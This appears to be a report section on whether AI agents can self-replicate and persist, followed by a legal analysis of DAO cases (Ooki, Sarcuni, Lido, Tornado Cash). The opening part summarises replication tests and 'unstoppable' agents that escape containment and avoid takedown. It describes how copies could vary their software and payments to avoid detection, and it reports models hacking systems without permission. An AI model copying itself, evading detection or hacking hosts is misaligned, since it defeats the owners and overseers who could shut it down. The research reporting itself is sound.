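The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows the same unevenness in two models from that period, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but had more varied results on other tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of the necessary abilities were improving by the third quarter of 2025, though only in controlled and simplified settings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) later judged Pan and colleagues' experiment weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously, and RepliBench weak evidence that they can't. Neither involved a model that kept copying itself through a realistic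 series of obstacles, such as finding resources and avoiding detection.

These tests used models that are now well behind the best. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in tests by Palisade Research, success at self-replication rose from about 5 per cent with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6 within a year. However, the Claude models copied a freely downloadable model because they can't access their own.

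How completely an agent can copy itself depends on whether its model is downloadable or closed. An agent that uses Claude, a closed model, can copy its program and memory to a new server and share its money with the copy, but both agents still send their requests to Anthropic. An agent built on a downloadable model can copy the model too, if it can find a machine powerful enough to run it.

The newest results concern small models that could run on very modest machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe experiments at Anthropic on whether models could spread across internet-connected household devices, such as Android TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger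 Chinese model, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. According to the Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), these tests left out some security steps, so success in them doesn't establish that the models could do the same against real defences.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that replicators carrying their own small model may be possible soon after. They expect such a replicator to double in number over a period of days. That is slow for malicious software but much faster than the seven months in the business example, because a program on stolen hardware pays neither the $1,000 nor the $500 a month.

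The most worrying kind of copying may not involve money. A program that breaks into devices needs no wallet, customers or hosting account, and it commits a crime whether or not anyone connected with it holds a financial licence. It is limited by the hardware it captures. A television box can't run the large models that do well-paid work, so such a program could make a great many copies of itself and still earn little. More capable agents might go after better machines, and Zhou and Freeman call the processors in data centres a clear target.

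All these tests measure what a model can do when told to replicate, not what it would do unprompted. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes people who deliberately release self-copying agents from agents that act on their own initiative. The first danger requires only a malicious or careless person, and the paper warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release such agents. For the second, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites several incidents in which models hacked real systems without permission during security tests. In one of them, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

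### "Unstoppable" agents and the owners of the hardware

Allen and colleagues warn about "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down. These could arise because somebody builds them to persist, or because an ordinary agent escapes its restricted environment and starts copying itself. Even an agent deployed for something harmless could cause damage, they add, because training rewards often capture the developer's aims imperfectly.

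Every copy of an agent runs on a machine whose owner can unplug it, but stopping all the copies depends on whether the owners know what they are hosting and act quickly enough. Allen and colleagues treat this as an open research problem when the agent uses decentralised infrastructure, where no single party has the authority or ability to intervene. Zhou and Freeman's TV boxes pose a similar problem, since a great many households would have to notice that they were hosting a copy. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic recommends securing devices but also preparing for a world where such replicators "are here to stay".

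"Unstoppable" is therefore best read as a claim that the agent can copy itself faster than its copies are removed, which may be harder than Qu and colleagues' inequality suggests. Suppose 100 copies are spread evenly over five hosting companies. If one company deletes its 20, the others can replace them in less than three months at 10 per cent monthly growth. But the copies run much the same code, may use the same model and perhaps pay from linked wallets. Once one company can recognise them, it can tell the other four, and all 100 could be deleted within a week. An average takedown rate doesn't capture this risk. The agent could reduce it by varying the copies' software, suppliers and payment methods, but that would cost money.

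Closed models are another common weak point, because their makers can refuse to serve an agent no matter where it runs. The newsletter Import AI (2026) argues that the makers will lose this control once downloadable models are good enough to support such agents, and that available computing power will then determine how far the agents spread.

In response to the hardware objection, Qu and colleagues argue that centralised control affects how common self-sustaining agents will be but can't prevent them from existing. They are probably right, since a few agents could survive for years with inattentive hosts. But how common they are is what matters for building up resources. An agent can't outgrow others while staying small enough to escape notice. If it rents thousands of servers, it becomes a major customer, and its supplier has good reason to ask who it is. Qu and colleagues answer that even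 rare agents could have a large effect, as early computer viruses did. That is a good reason to worry about damage, but a weaker reason to expect agents to become very wealthy.

### Renting from decentralised networks

An agent could avoid the big cloud companies by renting from a decentralised computing network such as Akash, Theta or io.net. These networks let owners of processors around the world rent them out for cryptocurrency or similar rewards. According to Allen and colleagues, Theta advertised savings of 50 to 70 per cent in late 2025, and Akash reported average savings of 70 to 85 per cent compared with Amazon's cloud.

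Those figures come from the networks themselves and compare their prices only with Amazon's, so the networks may not be cheaper than the cheapest conventional hosts. If the figures are right, the effect could still be large. Suppose the earlier agent spends $200 of its $500 monthly costs on servers. Saving 70 per cent of that would raise its monthly profit from $100 to $240, and the number of its copies would double in a little over three months instead of seven. The advantage would last until competitors rented the same machines.

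Training a large model on these networks is slow because the work must be split over many processors that constantly exchange enormous amounts of data over the public internet. The largest model Allen and colleagues know of in training on such a network has 72 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model from early 2025. They found no clear measurements of what this training costs compared with training in a single data centre. An agent could more plausibly pay to fine-tune an existing model, which takes far less data.

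Running a finished model is much easier. Allen and colleagues see it as a promising use for these networks when nobody needs an immediate answer, as in document review. A working agent could often tolerate a delay.

A large model is too expensive for a single small agent. DeepSeek-R1 can run on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost about $23,000 a month at an assumed price of $2 an hour each. The agent's whole budget of $500 would pay for one processor for about ten days. If a hundred copies of the agent shared the 16 processors, each would pay about $234 a month, which it might be able to afford. But the copies would then depend on one installation, and switching it off would stop them all.

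Capacity is harder to judge than price, because a low advertised rate doesn't show how many suitable processors are free. An agent that needs 16 fast processors close together has far fewer offers to choose from than one that needs a single ordinary server. As an agent grows, it would probably have to rent from larger and more professional suppliers, who may be easier for the authorities to identify.

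The owners of the machines can still shut the agent down, and they may be more tempted than a large cloud company to copy its private key and take its money. Sealed hardware would protect against this theft, but it narrows the choice of machines further. Without it, an agent would be wise to keep only a few days' funds on each rented computer and the rest somewhere safer.

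## How a court reached a DAO: the Ooki case

In June 2023 a US federal judge ordered Ooki DAO to pay $643,542 and take its website offline. The DAO had no office or officers, and no lawyer had appeared for it. The case is the best evidence so far that a regulator can act against an organisation with no company behind it. But the case relied heavily on evidence about a company that had run the same trading business until August 2021 and that company's two founders, who used their real names.

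### From a company to a DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, who both lived in Georgia, owned bZeroX LLC. From June 2019 the company ran the bZx Protocol, a set of smart contracts for betting on crypto prices with borrowed money. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) describes a trader who expects ether to rise against DAI, a dollar stablecoin. The trader deposits some ether as collateral. A contract borrows DAI from a pool funded by other users, swaps it for more ether on a separate exchange and locks up the ether it buys. The trader gets a token representing the position. At five times leverage, the trader would lose about half the collateral if ether fell 10 per cent. If the losses grow too large, the contracts liquidate the position automatically.

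By its own account, bZeroX collected about $50,000 in fees before June 2020 and about $500,000 between then and August 2021. It never registered with the CFTC or checked its customers' identities, and its website advertised the lack of checks as an advantage.

bZeroX claimed not to take custody of anyone's assets, but it had administrator keys to the contracts that let it rewrite the code, pause trading, block withdrawals and redirect the funds they held. In February 2020, after one or more traders had manipulated prices on the protocol at other users' expense, the company used the keys to stop trading and fix the code. It couldn't tell who was responsible because it hadn't identified its customers.

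On about 23 August 2021, bZeroX transferred control of its protocol to a DAO. After that, any change to the protocol required a vote by holders of its governance token. Kistner had explained the plan on a public call with users. He said that when regulators asked the founders to comply, the founders would be able to do nothing "because we've given it all to the community." The CFTC used this call as its main evidence that the founders believed a DAO would put the protocol beyond regulation.

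Customers still paid the same kinds of fees for the same kinds of trades. The day after the handover, Bean and Kistner proposed a budget for marketing, development and legal costs, which the token holders approved in September. In December the holders voted to compensate people who had lost money when a thief tricked one of the developers. They also renamed the organisation Ooki DAO. The CFTC later cited these votes to show that the holders were running a business together.

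### A settlement and a lawsuit on the same day

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced that it had settled with bZeroX and its founders and was suing the DAO. The CFTC's chairman, Rostin Behnam, presented both actions as a response to people who deliberately evade oversight at the expense of retail customers.

In the settlement, the company and the two founders agreed to pay $250,000 between them. For the period before the handover, the founders' liability was conventional, since they had controlled a company that offered leveraged trading to the public without registering. For the period afterwards, the CFTC found them personally liable because they had voted their tokens. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* reaches this result in four steps:

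1. An unincorporated association is a voluntary group of people, without a charter, who join by mutual consent to promote a common objective.
2. Ooki's token holders joined such a group when they voted, because voting was how they governed the protocol.
3. The group was in business for profit, since it charged fees and had distributed revenue to its members.
4. Under partnership law, the members of a for-profit association are personally liable for its debts.

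The agency did find two token holders liable, but they had agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings, and no court tested the reasoning.

The complaint against the DAO relied only on the first two steps. It named the DAO as the sole defendant and defined it as the token holders who had voted. The CFTC asked for an injunction that also covered those members, but it didn't ask the court to make any of them pay.

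Bean and Kistner were the two people best placed to organise a defence for the DAO, but the settlement also required them to stop taking part in it, including by voting, and to cooperate with the CFTC in any lawsuit against it.

### Serving papers through a chat box

A lawsuit can't normally go ahead until the plaintiff has "served" the defendant, which means delivering the complaint in a way the law accepts. Companies have to name someone to receive such papers. Ooki DAO had named nobody and had no postal address, but its website had a help chat box and a link to a forum where members discussed proposals.

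A paralegal at the CFTC posted the papers on Ooki DAO's forum, according to CoinDesk's *The CFTC Served Ooki DAO Papers by Posting Them* (2022), and the agency submitted them through the DAO's chat box at the same time. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, described the chat box as a small pop-up that invited visitors to "Ask us anything, or share your feedback". Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the method on 3 October in the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service*.

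Nobody appeared for the DAO, but four outside groups asked to be heard: the DeFi Education Fund, a community of lawyers and developers called LeXpunK, and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. Orrick treated their briefs as requests to reconsider his order. Some of them argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet. They also denied that Ooki's token holders formed an association, because the holders came and went and often disagreed. The DeFi Education Fund argued that the CFTC had to use a method of service likely to reach the voters identified in the complaint, and that a chat box and a forum didn't qualify. Others thought the agency should have found and served individual members.

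The CFTC's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Opposition to Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) replied that the DAO plainly knew about the case. On 28 September someone using the DAO's official Twitter account had confirmed that it had received the complaint and was discussing on the forum how to respond. The agency also said it was suing the group that voted on the protocol's budget and operations, not a technology, and pointed out that almost any association has changing membership and internal disagreements. It added that if a DAO can't be sued as an association, it can't sue either, so it would have no remedy against people who wronged it.

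At a hearing on 7 December, the lawyers mentioned that Bean and Kistner were token holders. According to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on DAO* (2022), Orrick said he had not known that the CFTC was aware of token holders in the United States. He told the CFTC to serve both founders, and it did.

Orrick ruled on 20 December that the CFTC had served the DAO properly. The court's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022) explains that California law lets a plaintiff serve an association by delivering the papers to a member and mailing a copy to the association's last known address. Mailing is impossible if the association has never had an address, so Orrick used a fallback rule that allows any method reasonably calculated to give the defendant actual notice. Courts had accepted service by email for two decades, and some had accepted social media. Davis Wright Tremaine's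 *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023) reports that he concluded the electronic messages were likely to reach at least some token holders, and that the later posts showed the DAO had received notice.

An organisation therefore can't avoid a lawsuit just by having no address. But Ooki was easier to serve because it had a public website, forum and Twitter account. A DAO or AI agent with no such channels would be harder to serve this way, though it would also have trouble attracting customers.

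### Why the token holders counted as an association

The same ruling decided whether the CFTC could sue the DAO. In California, an unincorporated association needs at least two members who join by mutual consent for a shared lawful purpose. Courts there also ask whether the group acts under a common name in circumstances where fairness requires treating it as a legal entity.

Orrick had little difficulty with the first requirement, because the token holders are persons, even though the software is not. When bZeroX controlled the protocol through its keys, the CFTC could have sued the company for how it used them. The keys had since passed to the token holders, so the agency could sue the holders as a group.

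The judge held that mutual consent requires members to agree to join, not to agree on every decision. Someone who loses a vote at a tennis club is still a member. Anyone who didn't want a say in governing Ooki could have sold the tokens or given them away.

The common purpose was to govern the DAO. Andreessen Horowitz disputed that this purpose was lawful, citing cases where California courts had refused to treat street gangs as associations. Orrick answered that running a commodity exchange is lawful if the people who run it follow the rules, and that the CFTC hadn't accused the holders of joining together to break them.

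On fairness, he reasoned that the protocol was allegedly operating in breach of federal law and that "someone must be responsible". That is a good reason to look for a responsible person, but it doesn't by itself show that the token holders are responsible. Their control of the keys is a much better reason to hold them responsible. If the founders had destroyed the keys instead of handing them over, the holders would have had no power to change or pause the contracts. They would still have had a website and a treasury to run, but the comparison with bZeroX would have been much weaker. The CFTC might then have had to rely on the founders' conduct in launching and promoting the protocol.

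The ruling left unclear who belonged to the group. The CFTC counted only people who had voted. Orrick suggested that holders who never voted also belonged, because the purpose of owning a token was to be able to vote, and neither the complaint nor the four groups had given another reason for owning one. But people obviously also buy governance tokens hoping the price will go up. On Orrick's reading, somebody who spent $20 on Ooki tokens as a gamble and forgot about them would be a member. He also thought that giving away the voting rights while keeping the token made no difference. He didn't have to settle any of this, since the CFTC only needed to show that a group existed.

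The definition also limits what the case means for AI agents. An agent isn't a legal person, so an agent and its sole operator don't make a group of two or more persons. A regulator would sue the operator directly. If nobody could find the operator, the Ooki ruling wouldn't help, because it provides a way to sue the people who collectively control a program, not the program itself.

### Judgment without a defendant

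The DAO still didn't appear, so the CFTC asked for a default judgment. The court then generally takes the properly stated facts in the complaint as true and decides whether they show a violation.

Orrick first had to decide whether his court had power over an organisation spread across the internet. Ties to the United States as a whole were enough, rather than the ties to a particular state that judges look for in many cases, because the Commodity Exchange Act lets the CFTC serve defendants anywhere in the country. The court's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) lists several such ties. The DAO offered the protocol to Americans. Kistner acted for the DAO, Bean advertised the protocol on Twitter, and some token holders voted, all while in the United States.

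Much of the specific evidence concerned the two founders. The CFTC would have had a much weaker case for jurisdiction over a DAO that had anonymous founders abroad and seriously tried to block American customers.

The Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. On the facts in the complaint, Orrick found that Ooki DAO had broken the law in three ways:

- It offered leveraged commodity trading to retail customers outside a registered exchange.
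- It acted as a futures commission merchant, a broker that takes orders and holds customers' collateral, without registering as one.
- It had no procedures for identifying customers or preventing money laundering, which such a broker must have.

The four groups had good lawyers and argued at length that a DAO isn't an association, so the legal questions got a proper hearing, but the facts did not. The groups seriously contested only one factual point, whether token holders could operate or control the protocol, and Orrick pointed again to the keys. He declined to adopt the detailed "findings of fact" that the CFTC had drafted for him. However, he overstated the founders' settlement when he wrote that they had "admitted" unlawful conduct in it. They had neither admitted nor denied the findings, although they had agreed that the CFTC could treat them as true in its other cases. Another federal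 judge may find Orrick's reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

The groups had warned in 2022 that the CFTC had designed the case to end in default. Orrick replied that the DAO knew about the lawsuit, so failing to appear would be a strategic decision. That is partly fair, because the holders had already approved spending on legal costs and could have voted to hire a lawyer. But under the CFTC's theory, anyone who cast that vote became a member of the association and could be personally liable. The founders had promised not to vote at all. Each token holder therefore had a good reason not to vote, even if the DAO as a whole would have gained from defending itself.

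### What the orders could achieve

The court's *Judgment* (2023), dated 8 June, contains four kinds of order. All of them depend on a person or a company doing something.

| Order | Who can put it into effect |
|---|---|
| Pay $643,542, which is $214,514 for each of the three violations | Token holders, by voting to pay from the treasury |
| Stop offering unregistered leveraged trading, acting as an unregistered broker and, while acting as a broker, operating without customer checks | Token holders, by using the keys to pause or change the contracts |
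| Never again trade futures and similar products, for itself or for others, or register with the CFTC | Registered exchanges and brokers, by refusing the DAO's business; the CFTC, by refusing to register it |
| Remove ooki.com and any other site the DAO uses for this trading | Whoever runs the site; any company hosting it or registering its domain name in the United States that receives notice of the order |

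The judgment doesn't act directly on the code. The protocol ran on three blockchains (Ethereum, Polygon and Binance Smart Chain), and Orrick gave no orders to the people whose computers maintain them. Closing the website wouldn't stop the contracts, so trading could continue unless someone with the power to pause them did so. Orrick seems to have recognised this. When the four groups objected to the website order, he answered that closing the site might be the only way to make the injunction effective.

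The website order is the most practical of the four because it also binds companies that did nothing wrong. A hosting company has an address and a business to protect, so it is likely to obey. The order also required these companies to preserve their records of the site and tell the CFTC about any other site the DAO ran. But it covers only services provided in the United States, so somebody could host a copy of the site elsewhere.

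The penalty is harder to enforce. If a company won't pay a judgment, a court can order its bank to hand over the money, but a smart-contract treasury has no bank. If the token holders refuse to pay, the CFTC needs to find DAO assets held by an exchange or another intermediary, or go after a member's own money. Going after a member would bring back the question of personal liability, which the agency had kept out of this lawsuit.

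The penalty was larger than the roughly $550,000 in total fees that bZeroX reported collecting while it ran the protocol. That is a serious sum for a small project, but it would hardly deter a DAO like Uniswap's, which voted to destroy tokens worth about $590 million. The CFTC had also asked in its complaint for customers to get their money back and for the DAO to give up its gains, but the judgment sets no amount for either.

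### Mersinger's dissent

Summer Mersinger, one of the CFTC's five commissioners, voted against both actions in September 2022. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger*, Mersinger (2022) agreed that an association can violate the Act and that the founders should answer for what bZeroX did. But she objected to making people liable for a DAO's violations on the grounds that they had voted in it.

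Mersinger's main argument was that the CFTC lacked legal authority to hold people liable for an association's violations just because they were members. The Commodity Exchange Act provides three grounds for holding one person responsible for another's violation: acting through an agent, knowingly helping, and control. The CFTC had instead taken its rule from state law, and for personal liability it cited two contract disputes and a slip-and-fall case. Mersinger didn't think a rule for collecting private debts allowed a government agency to impose penalties.

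She also thought the line between voters and non-voters was arbitrary. Suppose Alice and Bob hold the same tokens, and the only proposal that year has nothing to do with regulation. Alice votes and Bob forgets. Alice is now personally liable for any violation by the DAO, and Bob isn't. The same would be true if Alice had voted to bring the protocol into line with the law. The safest course for any token holder is never to vote, which makes a DAO less likely to start complying.

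Mersinger also complained that the CFTC had announced this rule in an enforcement action, without warning or public consultation. She would have charged Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting, because they had built the protocol, handed it to the DAO and kept promoting it, knowing what it did. That charge would have made them just as liable without putting every other voter at legal risk.

The agency's lawyers didn't answer her by name, but their November brief responded to similar complaints from the four groups. They argued that Ooki's members could have protected themselves by forming a company or using a special legal form offered by some states. Andreessen Horowitz had itself warned DAOs that operating without a legal entity wouldn't shield them from responsibility. The lawyers also said this lawsuit was the wrong place to argue about individual members' liability, because the DAO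 was the only defendant. After the judgment, the agency's head of enforcement, Ian McGinley, stressed the founders' motives and called the decision a "wake-up call" for anyone who adopts a DAO structure to get around the law (*Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*, 2023).

The lawyers' answer is a good reply to the claim that such lawsuits will end DAOs, since a group that wants protection can usually get it. It helps a small token holder like Alice much less, because she can't turn a DAO into a company on her own and may have bought her tokens long after the founders chose the structure. It also doesn't address Mersinger's argument about legal authority, which Orrick didn't need to rule on. Mersinger's alternative, charging the founders with aiding and abetting, seems better when they are known and have said publicly what they are doing. If they are anonymous,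 the regulator has nobody to charge this way, and the voters may be the only people it can find.

Orrick's broader view of membership would remove the unfairness between Alice and Bob, but only by making Bob a member too, which is not what Mersinger wanted.

### The CFTC after Ooki

The CFTC kept bringing DeFi cases, but against companies. In September 2023 it settled with three, Opyn, Deridex and ZeroEx. In another *Dissenting Statement*, Mersinger (2023) objected that the agency had lumped together cases with different facts, presumably to send a message. A year later Uniswap Labs, which develops Uniswap, paid $175,000 to settle a CFTC case over leveraged tokens that people could trade through its website.

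Mersinger (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement with Uniswap Labs*, pointed out that the rules were written for traditional intermediaries and that the CFTC still hadn't explained how a DeFi protocol could comply with them. Pham (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on DeFi Enforcement Action*, objected more narrowly that the record didn't describe the tokens well enough to show whether the CFTC had any authority over them.

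Each of these companies could be served in the usual way, hire a lawyer and pay a fine from a bank account. The CFTC didn't sue Uniswap's DAO or its token holders. When a company runs the most popular website for a protocol, a regulator can act against the company and avoid most of the problems that the Ooki case raised.

The agency's policy shifted when its leadership changed. Pham became acting chair in January 2025, and in February she reorganised the enforcement division, saying it would focus on fraud and stop "regulation by enforcement". In April she told staff to follow a new Justice Department policy on crypto. Under that policy, prosecutors generally don't charge failures to register unless the defendant knew of the requirement and deliberately ignored it. Mersinger left the commission that year to run the Blockchain Association, a crypto trade group.

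The Commodity Exchange Act stays the same when enforcement priorities change, so a later chair could bring another case like Ooki. Even under the 2025 policy, a founder would be taking a considerable risk by telling users on a public call that the aim is to have nothing to offer when regulators ask for compliance.

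## Who is liable when there is no company: token holders, developers and the operators of agents

The Ooki judgment ordered only the DAO to pay, not its members. Such a judgment is of little use to people who have lost money through a DAO whose treasury is empty or beyond a court's reach. In several California cases, people in this position have sued founders and investors personally, arguing that those who run a DAO for profit are partners in it. Prosecutors have also charged programmers over software that nobody can switch off. Both kinds of case matter for AI agents because nobody can sue or jail an agent.

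### How people become partners without meaning to

In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Most other American states have much the same rule. If Alice and Bob run a coffee cart together without setting up a company, they are partners even if they have never discussed it. Courts look at whether each person has a right to take part in managing the business, whether they share its profits, and whether they put in money, property or work. Sharing profits is strong evidence of a partnership, but California doesn't require it.

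Each partner can be liable for all the partnership's debts, which lawyers call joint and several liability. Suppose the cart's boiler burns a customer, who wins $100,000 in court. The cart is worth $5,000 and Bob has no money. The customer normally has to take the partnership's assets first, but can then collect the other $95,000 from Alice. Alice can ask Bob for his share, but he can't pay it. If the business had been a company and Alice had done nothing wrong herself, she would normally have lost only what she had invested.

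Partnership liability has some limits. People who join a partnership aren't personally liable for debts it already had, and a group that isn't in business for profit isn't a partnership, so a DAO that only makes charitable grants may fall outside the rule. Ignorance is a weaker defence. In Bartenwerfer v. Buckley (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a woman couldn't use bankruptcy to escape a debt that arose from her business partner's fraud, even if she didn't know about it.

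### Sarcuni: a stolen key and nineteen victims

In November 2021 a developer working for bZx DAO, as Ooki DAO was then called, opened a Word document attached to an email. Malware in the document gave a thief the developer's private key, which controlled all the funds the protocol held on two of its three blockchains. The thief took about $55 million. The DAO's compensation plan included "debt tokens" that it would gradually buy back, but the victims said full repayment would take thousands of years.

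In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), nineteen users who had each lost between $800 and $450,000 sued the DAO for negligence. They also sued its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, two of the founders' companies, and two investment firms, Hashed International and AGE Crypto. Judge Larry Burns of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let much of the case go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would support a valid claim, so Burns didn't find that anyone had been negligent, or even that anyone was a partner.

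The defendants barely disputed that the DAO was a group of people in business for profit, but argued that the tokens gave holders too little control to make them co-owners. Burns replied that a partner can have limited control. According to the complaint, holders could vote to hire people, change the organisation's goals and pay the treasury out to themselves, much as a company pays a dividend. The defendants also argued that exposing every holder to unlimited liability would radically expand partnership law. Burns answered that the DAO's founders had chosen not to register it as a company, and he quoted Kistner's remark about having "given it all to the community".

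On this reasoning, anyone who holds a token is a partner. The defendants pointed out that any victims who held tokens would then share liability for the theft of their own money. According to the complaint, none of the victims had a "meaningful" stake. Burns thought this could mean no stake at all, so he left the problem for later.

Kistner and the two investment firms stayed in the case because the plaintiffs alleged that they had taken part in the protocol's decisions, which required holding tokens. Both firms denied ever holding any. Burns wouldn't accept a denial without evidence, but offered to let the parties look into that question first. He dismissed the claims against the founders' companies because the plaintiffs didn't allege that either company had held tokens or helped to manage the DAO.

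Burns also dismissed the claims against Bean, although he thought the complaint plausibly alleged that Bean was a partner. Bean lived in Georgia, and his only alleged tie to California was talking to Kistner about the business after Kistner moved there. In the Ooki case, a federal statute had allowed the court to count a defendant's ties to the whole country, but no such statute applies to an ordinary negligence claim. The victims could try again with more evidence or sue Bean where he lived. If a DAO had partners in thirty countries, its victims might have to file many separate lawsuits.

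The defendants also described the protocol as "non-custodial", meaning that users kept control of their own assets. Burns found the label meaningless when one stolen key could empty users' accounts. The same reasoning would apply to a company that says its customers' agents hold their own money while an employee keeps a master key.

### Samuels: which investors were partners

Lido DAO offers staking. Ethereum pays its validators, but each must put up at least 32 ether as security, worth about $99,000 in November 2024. Lido pools ether from people who have less, or who don't want to run the software, and keeps 5 per cent of the rewards. Holders of its token, LDO, choose the validators. According to the complaint, Lido had more than 70 employees and more than $30 billion staked, which would earn it about $50 million a year.

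Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO on an exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss that June. He sued on behalf of everyone who had bought LDO since December 2022, claiming that it was a security and that Lido had broken the law by not registering it. According to *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025), such claims are popular partly because buyers who win can get their money back without proving fraud.

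In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Samuels sued four American investment firms as well as the DAO, because two of Lido's founders lived in Cyprus and the Cocos Islands and the third's whereabouts were apparently unknown. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California kept three of the firms in the case.

| Investor | What it bought | What it allegedly did in the DAO | Result |
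|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 100 million LDO, a tenth of the supply | Guided Lido's development, wrote code and checked it | Stayed in |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $70 million of LDO | Announced that it would take part in governance and gave a view on Lido's priorities | Stayed in |
| Dragonfly | $25 million of LDO, then more | Voted for the DAO to sell it more tokens and looked forward to a more active role | Stayed in, though Chhabria found this a closer call |
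| Robot Ventures | Part of a sale of 30 million LDO | Nothing beyond buying | Dismissed, but Samuels may ask to add it again |

Samuels had a narrower theory than the victims in Sarcuni. He counted as partners only those who could "meaningfully participate" in running Lido, which in practice meant large holders. Chhabria accepted this for the time being, but he said the evidence might show that the partnership included only the founders, or everyone who had ever voted or held a token. Like Burns, he ruled on the complaint, not the evidence.

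The investors objected that a DAO doesn't work like a partnership. In California, a new partner normally needs every existing partner's consent, and the partnership must buy out anyone who leaves, whereas anyone can buy or sell LDO on an exchange. Chhabria replied that partners can change these rules by agreement, even an unspoken one, and that Lido's founders had apparently done so by designing a DAO that anyone could join by buying tokens. That reasoning is more convincing for Paradigm, which negotiated its entry, than for somebody who bought $50 of LDO on a phone without knowing there was an agreement to join.

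Lido didn't respond to the lawsuit at first. A proposal on its forum, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, warned of a default judgment and asked for 200,000 DAI, roughly $200,000, to pay a company called Dolphin CL to seek dismissal. Dolphin then told the court that Lido was just autonomous software that nobody owned, and that the token holders' votes were only "polls". Chhabria answered that, according to the complaint, Lido kept a treasury and hired staff, which are things people do. The funding proposal fits his view better than Dolphin's, because it treated the token holders' vote as a way to authorize spending.

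The ruling alarmed the industry. The general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, whose firm was a defendant, warned that even posting in a forum could now make somebody liable, according to The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*. Chhabria's holding was not that broad, but he left open where liability begins, so a cautious lawyer would be unlikely to tell a client to post freely. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* warns that active token holders may be personally liable. That risk discourages people from taking part in governance, an objection Mersinger raised in the Ooki case.

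Since then, the litigation has mostly been about whether these disputes belong in court or in private arbitration. In September 2025 the same court held that the right to move the Lido dispute to arbitration had lapsed, because nobody had invoked it until the lawsuit was well under way. In Houghton, buyers of another DAO's token had sued its founder and investors as partners. A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion in that case the following month, as Donoho reports, but neither ruling settled who was a partner.

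### Tornado Cash: writing code or running a business

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that breaks the visible link between a payment's source and its destination. A user deposits a standard amount, such as 10 ether, into a smart contract that holds many identical deposits. The user later withdraws the same amount to a new address by submitting a mathematical proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Its developers, Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, gave up the power to change its main contracts in 2020, so nobody can now alter or stop those contracts.

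In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars. Six users sued, and Coinbase funded the case. The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. In Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury (2024), a federal appeals court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts weren't property. The court reasoned that owners can exclude others from their property, but not even the developers could stop anyone, including the North Korean hackers, from using these contracts. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025.

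The ruling covers only contracts that nobody can change. It does not extend to the money inside them, because each deposit still belongs to whoever made it. The judges were interpreting a sanctions statute, so they had no reason to decide whether the developers had committed a crime.

In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Pertsev, one of the makers of Tornado Cash, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He argued that he had only written software and couldn't control what people did with it. The court held that Tornado Cash worked as its makers had designed it, so they were responsible for how it operated, including their inability to stop it. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left detention with an electronic tag to prepare his case.

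In New York, prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. His lawyers said he had never held users' money and couldn't block anyone. Prosecutors concentrated on what the developers did around the contracts. The developers ran the website that most people used. They also set up a system that required intermediaries, who submitted withdrawals for a fee, to hold Tornado Cash's own token, and the developers owned a lot of that token. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the accusation that the service should have registered with FinCEN, but kept the one that Storm had knowingly helped to move criminal money.

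In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge and couldn't agree on the other two. In September he asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him despite the verdict. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent isn't a crime, and that the department wouldn't bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software whose developers don't control users' assets. As with the CFTC, a later administration could change that policy. The House version of the CLARITY Act would give developers more lasting protection, at least from the licensing rules.

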